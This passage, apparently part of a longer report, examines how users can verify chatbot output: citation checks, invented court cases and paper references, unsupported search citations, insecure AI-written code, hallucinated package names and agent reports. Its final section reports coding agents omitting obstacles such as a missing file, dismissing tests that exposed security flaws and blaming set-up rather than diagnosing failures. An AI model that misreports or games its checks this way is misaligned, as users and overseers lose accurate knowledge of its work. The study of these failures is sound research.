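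Ahuja (2026), who favours the emphasis on checking, provides some evidence of this. *The Checking Problem* argues that an AI tool's value in a regulated firm depends less on how often it is right than on how much of its output people still have to check. The study ran four language models on six kinds of financial paperwork, in 72 combinations of task, model and set-up. In 57 of these, the tool got everything right in a single demonstration. Only 32 of the 57 also met a stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy, the same output on repeated runs, genuine quotations from the source and stated confidence that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Of the 25 that fell short, 22 missed the accuracy requirement, though only two of those missed that requirement alone. Ahuja concedes that accuracy is the main constraint. The count depends on the 99% threshold, which Ahuja chose, but a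 tool that is less accurate than a firm needs leaves staff with errors to find, however well it cites its sources.

The weak form, which puts verifiability first and accuracy second, fits the formula better. But "first" can only mean that users should begin by asking whether they can check an answer. A checkable answer isn't always safer, since a 20% error rate with good checking can cause more harm than a 1% error rate with none.

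### Repairs, false alarms and long answers

The basic formula assumes that catching an error removes the whole loss. If the user then loses *R* repairing the answer, the check saves only *L* − *R* per error caught, and it is worth doing when *pd*(*L* − *R*) > *c*. If the only repair is to redo the job by hand, *R* may be so large that catching the error saves little.

Checks also raise false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. At these rates, if 5% of 1,000 ratings were wrong, the experts would catch 22 errors and dispute 95 correct ratings, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken. If 20% were wrong, they would catch 88 errors and dispute 80 correct ratings, so about half of their objections would be mistaken. The same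 doubt about an answer should therefore carry less weight when the chatbot is more accurate, which is another reason for users to know its error rate. If a false alarm does harm *F* and the check wrongly flags a share *f* of correct answers, the check is worthwhile only when *pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fF*.

An error rate also depends on whether it counts single statements or whole responses. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a program written entirely by AI, found that about 6% of the checkable facts in the assistants' responses and about 10% of their diagnoses of what had caused a fault were wrong. A response usually contains several such statements, and more than a fifth of responses contained at least one error. A user who takes 6% as the chance that a response contains an error will check too little.

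Long answers are also harder to check. Bańka and Chudziak consider a reader who can check only five claims, picked at random, in a text that contains two false ones. The reader finds at least one false claim 78% of the time if the text has 10 claims, 24% if it has 40, and 12% if it has 80. As the text grows from 10 to 80 claims, the share of false claims falls from 20% to 2.5%, so the longest text is the most accurate by the usual measure, but passing a spot check is also the weakest evidence that it has no false claims. Suppose half of the texts of each length contain two false claims and the rest none. To be 80% sure that a text that passes has no false claims, the reader would have to check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. A reader who knows which claims matter, or which look doubtful, can do better than a random sample.

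### Very low error rates

Checking can stop being worthwhile if errors become rare enough. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check that catches 90% of errors and protects against a $100 loss is worth 9 cents, or a few seconds of most people's time. Users who keep checking such answers are wasting effort.

Higher stakes can change this. If an accepted error costs a million dollars, the same check is worth $900. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) gives the example of American lawyers, who now check AI-written briefs before filing them because courts punish invented citations and clients can sue for malpractice. These penalties raised *L* and made checking worthwhile without any change in the chatbots.

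A larger volume of answers can increase total harm, but it doesn't necessarily make each check more worthwhile. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that has to approve new products. Developers who use AI send it three times as many applications as before, and the agency makes half as many mistakes per application. The number of harmful approvals still rises by half. But checking *N* answers instead of one brings *N* times the benefit and takes *N* times the work. Volume matters when a single effort protects many answers. If a set of automatic tests costs $1,000 to write and saves 9 cents per answer, it recovers its cost after about 11,000 answers. Developers and large organisations are therefore often in a better position than individual users to act on rare errors.

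Someone also has to establish that the error rate is low. If *k* answers are checked and all are correct, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*k*. Showing that a chatbot is below the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example therefore takes 352 answers of the same kind, all checked and all correct. A threshold of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Hardly any user will do this, so a person who wants to stop checking needs accuracy figures from someone who has done the checking.

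### Verification in the wider economy

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (February 2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce resource. They give every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is good and divided by the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment in a start-up.

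Automating a task is worthwhile if it costs less than the human wage, and verifying the result is affordable if it costs less than a fixed budget. Together these two conditions create four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

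More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. Automation also removes the entry-level work that trains experts. This makes verification more expensive and moves tasks from left to right. Both changes enlarge the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have a reason to use unverified AI output. Catalini told Murray that "if we do not invest in verification, we're accumulating hidden risk" (*Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*).

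This is a theoretical result, and much of it follows from the assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they assume that people don't replace the lost practice with enough other training. They don't estimate from data how many tasks fall into each zone or how fast the zones are changing. Their model treats each task as either affordable to verify or not, so it can't represent a check that catches half of the errors. The delay before the truth emerges is also a rough measure of the cost of checking, since a false citation in a report may go undiscovered for years even though a search would have exposed it in a minute. The economists partly allow for this by treating better inspection tools as a way to shorten the delay.

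The paper also does not show that accuracy is unimportant. It contains no error rate as such, but it includes a measure of how well AI systems follow human intentions, which it calls alignment. The harm from unverified work is proportional to (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share), much as accepted errors are proportional to *p*(1 − *d*). If alignment were perfect, this harm would be zero even if nobody verified anything.

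By the rule above, a check is worth at most *pdL*, so people should be willing to spend less on verification as errors become rarer. The update to the builder's chatbot cut that amount from $8 to $2.50. A $5 check became too expensive, and the task moved from the Safe Industrial Zone to the Runaway Risk Zone, even though the builder's own expected loss fell. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong and an error loses $100, any check that costs more than a cent is too expensive, but the expected loss is also only a cent. A task in the Runaway Risk Zone is dangerous if errors are common or cause large losses, or if the people who skip the check leave others to bear the losses. The economists worry mainly about this last case, and one of their remedies is to make firms liable for the harm, which raises the amount firms are willing to spend on verification.

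## Citations that exist, and citations that support the claim

A citation gives readers something outside the chatbot to check an answer against, but they can usually confirm quickly only that the source exists. Checking whether the source supports the answer takes longer, and checking whether other sources contradict it may take longer than researching the question from scratch.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a range of such checks for legal work. Hicks writes for Free Law Project, an American non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free collection of court records. Anyone can use CourtListener's lookup page to see whether a case exists, but they have to read the case carefully to see whether it supports the point. To find out whether a later court has overturned it, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat earlier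 ones and usually requires a paid subscription. Only a lawyer who knows the client and their case can recognise an argument that hurts the client.

The table below extends this idea to citations of any kind. It gives rough estimates of the effort needed to check one citation, assuming the reader can get the source.

| Question | Check | Rough cost | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up and compare title, author and date | A minute, usually free | Anything about its content |
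| Is the quotation in it? | Search the text for the quoted words | A minute or two | Quotations out of context, false paraphrases |
| Does it support the sentence? | Read the relevant passage, and often what surrounds it | Ten minutes to several hours, plus some expertise | Whether the source is right or still valid |
| Is it still good authority? | Use a citator for a case, or look for a retraction or newer edition | A few minutes, often with a paid subscription | Faults that nobody has yet recorded |
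| Did the answer leave out a contrary source? | Search the subject independently | Hours, with no clear end | Whatever the search fails to find |

The effort required mostly increases from top to bottom, although a lawyer who already pays for a citator can run a case through it faster than they can read the case.

Even checking that a cited source exists takes some care. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes published papers containing invented references with identification numbers that lead to real but unrelated papers. A working link proves little unless the reader compares the titles. A failed lookup doesn't prove that a source is fake either, since the source may be obscure or the citation may contain a typing error. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, reports that a manual check of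 464 suspicious references could confirm only 30 as invented, under a deliberately strict standard.

How far down the table a user should check depends on the error rate. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and any bad citation leads to a $2,500 fine, the amount in two cases described below. A one-minute lookup costs $5. If it catches every invented case, it is worthwhile when more than 0.2% of the citations are fake. Half an hour of reading costs $150, which is worthwhile only if the chatbot misdescribes more than 6% of the cases it cites. Often the client could also lose the case, and these higher stakes lower both thresholds.

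### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawsuit became the standard example of a chatbot's invented citations. *Robert Fletcher versus Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated* (Elrod, 2026), an appeals court's ruling on a later incident, states that the brief in *Mata* cited seven nonexistent cases. For one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the brief gave a volume and page number and listed a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, among those who had decided it. These details made the citation look plausible to anyone who only read the brief, but a reader who looked up the page would have found a different case.

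Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). People without a lawyer account for most of them. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection, which includes suspected cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of its entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. These figures don't show which group makes more mistakes per filing, because nobody knows how many filings by either group involve AI.

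The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The database can't settle either point, since it covers only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI. If nobody looked up an invented case or read a misdescribed one, the filing isn't in the database. The counts for the latest quarters may also rise as more decisions come to light.

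The court record is evidence against a simple reading of the claim that users should learn what they can verify. Few things in a chatbot's answer are easier to verify than whether a case exists, and lawyers have the training, the databases and a strong incentive to check. Yet invented cases have repeatedly reached judges. An invented case is hard to notice because nothing on the page prompts a check. Even opposing lawyers, who have every reason to look for faults, can miss it. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* recounts that in the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers became aware of the fabricated citations only after the court had demanded an explanation.

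Being hard to notice is only part of the explanation, though. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent and promised not to do it again. According to one of the judges, he then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". By then, he knew that his citations could be fake and that somebody could easily find out.

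Users therefore need to know that citations can be checked and to have a habit of checking each one, whether or not it looks suspicious. Software can automate this check. Besides its lookup page, Free Law Project offers developers a tool that compares all the citations in a document with more than 18 million on record and flags those it can't find.

### Real cases, wrongly described

Elrod observes that AI errors in court filings are now often false quotations from real cases, or false statements about them, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. The brief in *Fletcher*, filed in 2025, contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. It attributed invented quotations to the Supreme Court and to the other side's brief. It also cited a 1983 decision, *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when it had upheld one.

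Looking up the case names would not have exposed any of this. The lawyer could have caught the false quotations by searching each decision for the quoted words, which takes a minute or two. The mistake about *Lewis* contains no quotation, so a reader has to open the decision to find out how it ended. That is quick for a lawyer but harder for someone who has never read a judgment. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 after concluding that she had taken no steps to verify what the AI wrote.

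A brief filed in Delaware in January 2026 shows how an error can become harder to check. According to *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a letter from the judge, the opposing side reported five days after the filing that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. The lawyer who had signed it admitted that AI had been used without verification and submitted a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. He then insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

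One of them, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, is a real decision from 2002. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the company's. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for one's own benefit and contains no such principle, but the subjects are close enough that a reader who only glanced at the decision might accept the citation. Before the correction, a reader could have caught a fabricated quotation by searching for its words. Now that the quotation marks are gone, a failed search proves nothing, and the reader has to read through the decision.

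*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that more than 200 employees had completed the firm's AI training. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the sources himself. In November the judge ordered him to pay $2,500.

A citator would not have helped with *Perconti* either, since it reports whether courts still follow a decision, not whether a brief describes it correctly. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for the wrong point passes a citator search, and may look right on a quick skim because it comes from a related area of law.

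The opposite can also happen, when a brief correctly describes a decision that a later court has set aside. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on such decisions. The models also conceded points unnecessarily and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer can catch a dropped argument by comparing the new brief with the old one, but there may be no earlier document that lists the contrary cases a chatbot has left out. In court, the other side has a reason to raise those cases. Someone who asks a chatbot about a dispute with a landlord has no opponent reading the answer, at least until the dispute reaches court.

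### Invented references in accepted papers

Invented references can also get past expert reviewers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and people then checked the references that the software had flagged. They found 100 invented references in 53 papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each of those papers.

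Reviewers probably miss invented references because spot checks rarely find them. Suppose an affected paper lists 50 references, two of which are invented (about the average number here). A reviewer who looks up five at random has a 19% chance of picking at least one of the two. Since only about one paper in 90 was affected, the reviewer would find an invented reference in fewer than one paper in 450. Few people keep up a tedious check that so rarely finds anything, but a program can look up every reference in every paper.

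Other counts show the problem growing. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that confirmed invented references at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 across seven publications in 2026. In an extreme case, 18 of the 30 references in a published paper on urinary surgery were fabricated.

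Much larger audits have also been done, but their estimates of the scale differ. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises one by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* that covered about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026.

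Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report far higher numbers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They tried to match the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Some references always fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The share that failed was roughly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and the researchers attribute the rise to AI. By August 2025 it was between 0.21% and 1.91% of references, depending on the collection. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

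They estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The *Lancet* audit counted individual fabrications but checked only references with an identification number, so it would have missed invented references without one. The statistical method includes those but can't identify which references are fake, and it would also count failed matches from any other cause that became more common after 2022. In both audits, invented references are a small but quickly growing share of all references.

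Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so a spot check easily misses them. On the preprint server arXiv, an estimated 79% of invented references got past the moderators, who don't systematically audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication. Editors, reviewers and the researchers themselves had removed only about 15% of the invented references by then.

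Experienced researchers seem less likely to cite invented references. Senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers. Larger teams also had lower rates of invented references. Both findings fit the idea that someone who knows a field notices an unfamiliar title, though inexperienced researchers may also rely on chatbots more. Invented references that name a real researcher tend to name a prominent one with many publications, which makes the reference look more plausible.

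Looking up references may also become less reliable. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lists a growing number of papers that exist only as citations in other papers. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so their method would miss a made-up title that enough papers had copied. A reader who wants to be sure a paper exists has to open it rather than rely on the search result.

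They think that real citations that don't support the claim are more common than invented ones, and harder to detect. Their audit couldn't measure this, because matching titles doesn't show what a paper says.

### How often cited pages support the answer

Chatbots that search the web attach links to their answers. The linked pages usually exist, but they may not support the text. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people compare the answers of four search services with the pages they cited. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about three quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

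Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, measured the same thing for AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 health questions and got an overview for 96% of them. A program then compared 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them and classified 47% as supported. People who checked a sample were more lenient. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that the pages supported about 57% of the statements (uncertainty range 45% to 69%).

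In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice. Another fifth of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. Overviews without any sources were most common for high-risk questions (18%, against 6% for low-risk ones), partly because the high-risk questions included long conversations that people would not normally type into a search engine.

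Estimates vary widely with the questions and the method. Agnoli and colleagues mention another study of Google's overviews in which only 11% of claims lacked support, but that study used simpler, non-medical questions and a language model as the judge. A user can't infer from such figures whether a particular link is good, but citations on medical questions are clearly wrong often enough that the link is worth opening when the answer matters.

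A statement can still be false when its source supports it. The researchers also had an AI model grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews whose statements were better supported by their sources were no more accurate or complete than the others, and overviews without sources scored about the same as those with them. Good citations are therefore a poor sign of a good medical answer, though a supported sentence may still be more likely to be true than an unsupported one, since the comparison was between whole overviews. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found something similar for news. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of six models but came third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them second most often and came fifth. This is weak evidence on its own because it covers only six models.

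Omissions are one reason an overview can be poor even when its citations support its claims. Of the points overviews lost on the physicians' criteria for accuracy, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. Opening every link would not reveal a missing warning, so to find one the reader would have to consult a physician or read a good independent guide to the condition.

### Opening the links

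People seldom open the links. Agnoli and colleagues cite a study by Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of the Pew Research Center, who analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a link inside it in only 1% of visits. They also clicked on ordinary search results less often, in 8% of visits versus 15% without a summary. Many searches are about trivial matters that aren't worth checking, so not clicking isn't always a mistake. The study doesn't show how often people open links when they ask a chatbot about something important.

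The time it takes to check sources may explain part of this. The health overviews averaged 283 words, which takes a little over a minute to read, and those with sources cited an average of 8.5. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes two minutes, so a full check would take 17 minutes. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) counted an average of 4 cited pages per answer for ChatGPT and nearly 5 for DeepSeek. A reader with less time can open only the links for the one or two statements that would change a decision.

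Citations give readers a way to catch errors, but they may also make readers less inclined to look for them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, but they chose whether to check, so some may have done so because they already had doubts.

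## Code and calculations that run but are wrong

People often describe code as the most verifiable thing a chatbot produces, because a computer can do much of the checking. A misspelt command usually stops the program with an error message that gives the line number. Programmers can also write tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, and a computer can run hundreds of these tests in seconds. Code therefore comes close to Wei's ideal of a verifiable task.

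Running a program shows that it starts and gives a certain result for a certain input. It doesn't show what happens with inputs nobody tried, whether an attacker could misuse the program, how hard it will be to change later, or whether it does what the user wanted. For example, a program can add up the wrong column without producing an error.

Tests catch some of these errors, but a program can pass every test and still fail an important requirement that the test writer forgot. In a blog post on the limits of verification, Keles asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system.

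### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a company lets customers download documents from a folder called /safedir. A chatbot writes this function, in the programming language Python, to keep them out of every other folder:

```python
def open_document(path):
    if path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(path)
    return None
```

The function opens a file if its path begins with "/safedir" and otherwise returns nothing. Here is what it does with four paths:

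| Path | What it should do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/invoice.pdf | Open the file | Opens the file |
| /etc/passwd | Refuse | Refuses |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | Refuse | Opens /etc/passwd |
| /safedir-old/salaries.txt | Refuse | Opens the file |

Someone who tried only the first two paths would reasonably conclude that the function works. In the third, the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path starts in /safedir but leads to a system file outside it that lists the computer's user accounts. The fourth leads to a different folder whose name begins with the same letters. Either error takes a second to confirm, but only a user who thinks of such a path will test it. A safer function would first work out where the path leads, then check that the destination is inside the folder.

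This task comes from an early experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 could not, though everyone could search the web. On the file task, 12% of those with the assistant wrote a secure function, compared with 29% of those without it. The assistant's code often checked only whether the path started with "/safedir". One participant asked it to refuse files outside the folder, got a function much like the one above, and submitted it.

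In another task, participants had to add a student's name to a database. With the assistant, 36% wrote code that would let a visitor run database commands by entering them as part of the name, compared with 7% without it. Yet on every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answer was secure. One participant with the assistant wrote tests for a function that signs messages and submitted it once it passed. The function was insecure, but the tests only checked whether it worked.

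The experiment was small, and the difference in security across all five tasks was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.056). Codex was also far weaker than current models. Later studies have tested professional programmers and better assistants.

### Working programs with security holes

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers do two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and one without AI. Everyone produced a working program for the easier task, which was to connect securely to a server. The harder task was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission. Of the 22 developers who tried this without Copilot, 10 got it to work, in an average of 62 minutes, compared with 20 of the 22 who used Copilot, in an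 average of 23 minutes.

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the researchers had told the developers that they would assess security. For example, none of the programs for the easier task checked that the name on a server's digital certificate, which proves the server's identity, matched the server they were meant to reach. Such a program connects normally when the developer tries it, and it still appears to work when it wrongly accepts an attacker's certificate for a different server.

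This study doesn't confirm that AI makes code less secure. But without Copilot, more than half of the developers failed to get the harder program working, and they could see that it didn't work. With Copilot, most had a working program with security holes they couldn't see. Developers said their solution was not secure after only 11 of the 88 tasks.

Asking Copilot to look for security problems helped with some of them. The researchers added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved chats. Copilot then replaced an outdated encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases, but added the missing name check in only 42%. On the Gmail task, it warned about passwords and keys stored in the open but never mentioned three other weaknesses.

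More recent models write working code more reliably, but much of it is still insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started with 150 real programs with a known security hole. The researchers removed the part with the hole (a function, a file or a larger section) and asked six coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own, to rebuild it. The agents worked from a description that covered what the part should do but didn't mention security. One set of hidden tests then checked whether the program worked, and another carried out the original attack on it.

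Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, depending on the agent. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack in 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 24.7% of tasks and produced working code in about 89%, so roughly 72% of its working solutions were open to attack. A user who tried out these vulnerable solutions would have had no reason to reject them.

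In one case, the agent Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports files uploaded by users. It wrote its own tests, fixed a fault they found with damaged files, and finished with all 33 checks passing. The feature also passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked, but it failed all four security tests because it read the files with a standard tool that also executes instructions hidden in them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted version of the tool and passed.

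The agents did best at preventing memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved area. They produced working, secure code in 34% of those tasks, compared with 2% of tasks where the server had to refuse to fetch certain addresses and under 1% where the program had to withhold certain data. Wu and colleagues explain that careful programmers include memory checks anyway, whereas the other protections depend on a policy that the description doesn't state. Someone who doesn't know which data is confidential can't find a leak by reading the code either.

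These percentages don't apply to code in general, because every task involves a place where a human developer had already left a security hole, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. There are fewer chances to make such mistakes in most of an ordinary program. Both leading agents also have newer versions now.

When the researchers added one sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Sol produced working, secure code in 46.2% of tasks instead of 24.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only about one point. Users who can't check security can therefore still reduce the risk by asking for secure code, although nearly half of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions remained vulnerable. The reminder hardly helped with confidential data or forbidden addresses, where the agent would have had to work out the policy itself.

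*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) also found exploitable holes in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote for a different set of tasks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 170 cases in which an agent's code passed the initial checks but did not meet the task's security goal. In 52 of them, the agent introduced a new hole during the repair. Ten of those 52 involved a password or key written directly into the code, which reviewers easily overlook because the login code around it is often correct. Experience may not protect programmers much. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers at work and found that their years of programming before AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how secure their results were.

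### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Tests can also miss problems unrelated to security. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade models' solutions to real problems reported in open-source projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

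That figure allows for disagreement between reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR measured the AI changes against this baseline instead of against 100%.

The tests missed errors in some of the rejected changes, which either didn't solve the reported problem or solved it but broke something else. Many others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A user who needs a program once may not care about that, but it makes every later change harder for someone who has to maintain the program for years, and tests run now can't show how much harder.

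The rejection rate is probably lower for current agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding benchmarks that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution among them for only one problem.

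Programmers complain most about code that is nearly right. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% of respondents to the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" as a problem, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes longer. The question, quoted in Tech.co's *Survey*, asked which problems people had encountered. One bad experience was enough to choose an answer, so the 66% doesn't measure how much AI code is faulty. Our World in Data notes that the respondents aren't a random sample, since frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. The answers also cover only the errors that programmers noticed.

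### Invented packages

Programs rely heavily on packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published. A programmer installs one by typing its name, and the computer fetches it from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Chatbots sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, much as they cite papers that don't exist.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned were invented. An earlier study that asked 2024 models the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Open models have therefore caught up, while the best commercial ones have barely improved. The test didn't include the largest models or agents that can look up a package before recommending it, either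 of which might do better.

An invented package is normally one of the easiest errors to catch, because the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name for free, and neither registry reviews new uploads. If an attacker publishes harmful software under a name that chatbots tend to invent, the installation succeeds without an error message and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

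Of 2,282 package names the models had invented, 25 were in a registry about six months later, at least one of them with harmful software. The others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve such names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed for containing harmful software. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker can reach users of several chatbots by registering one of them. More than half of these names differ from a real package's name by a single character, so a programmer who only glances at one may not notice the error.

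As with citations, a lookup shows that a package with that name exists, but not that it is the right one. A programmer can learn more from the package's age, its publisher and whether well-known projects use it. A failed lookup can also mislead. For example, Python code that imports "yaml" is correct, although the package is called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct code like this as invented, and fixing this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

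### When an agent reports on its own work

Someone who asks a chatbot for a function at least sees the code. A coding agent may change dozens of files, run the program, fix what fails and finish with a short report, which is often all the user reads. That report may be wrong even if the code is right, as with the mistaken diagnoses in *Between the Commits*. It may also leave out something the user needed to know.

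OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) gives a recent example of such omissions. In two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

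Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up the sales of twelve shops, and the file for one of them is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports the total. If it mentions the missing file, the manager can find it or wait for it. If it doesn't, the total may still look plausible, because total sales can normally vary by that much from month to month. The manager can still catch the error by asking for a list of the files the agent used, but only if it occurs to them that one could be missing.

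Even a true report of passing tests may mean little if the agent wrote the tests. *DualGauge* (2025) describes agents that ran their code against their own tests and submitted it once those passed, without consulting the requirements. If an agent misunderstands a request, its tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding. The agents in this study started from an empty folder, and the researchers don't extend the finding to existing projects that already have tests. Wu and colleagues also had security experts read 120 failed attempts. Kimi-K3's own tests sometimes revealed a security problem, but it decided that the test was too strict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often blamed the computer's set-up for a failure instead of running the scripts that would have shown the cause.

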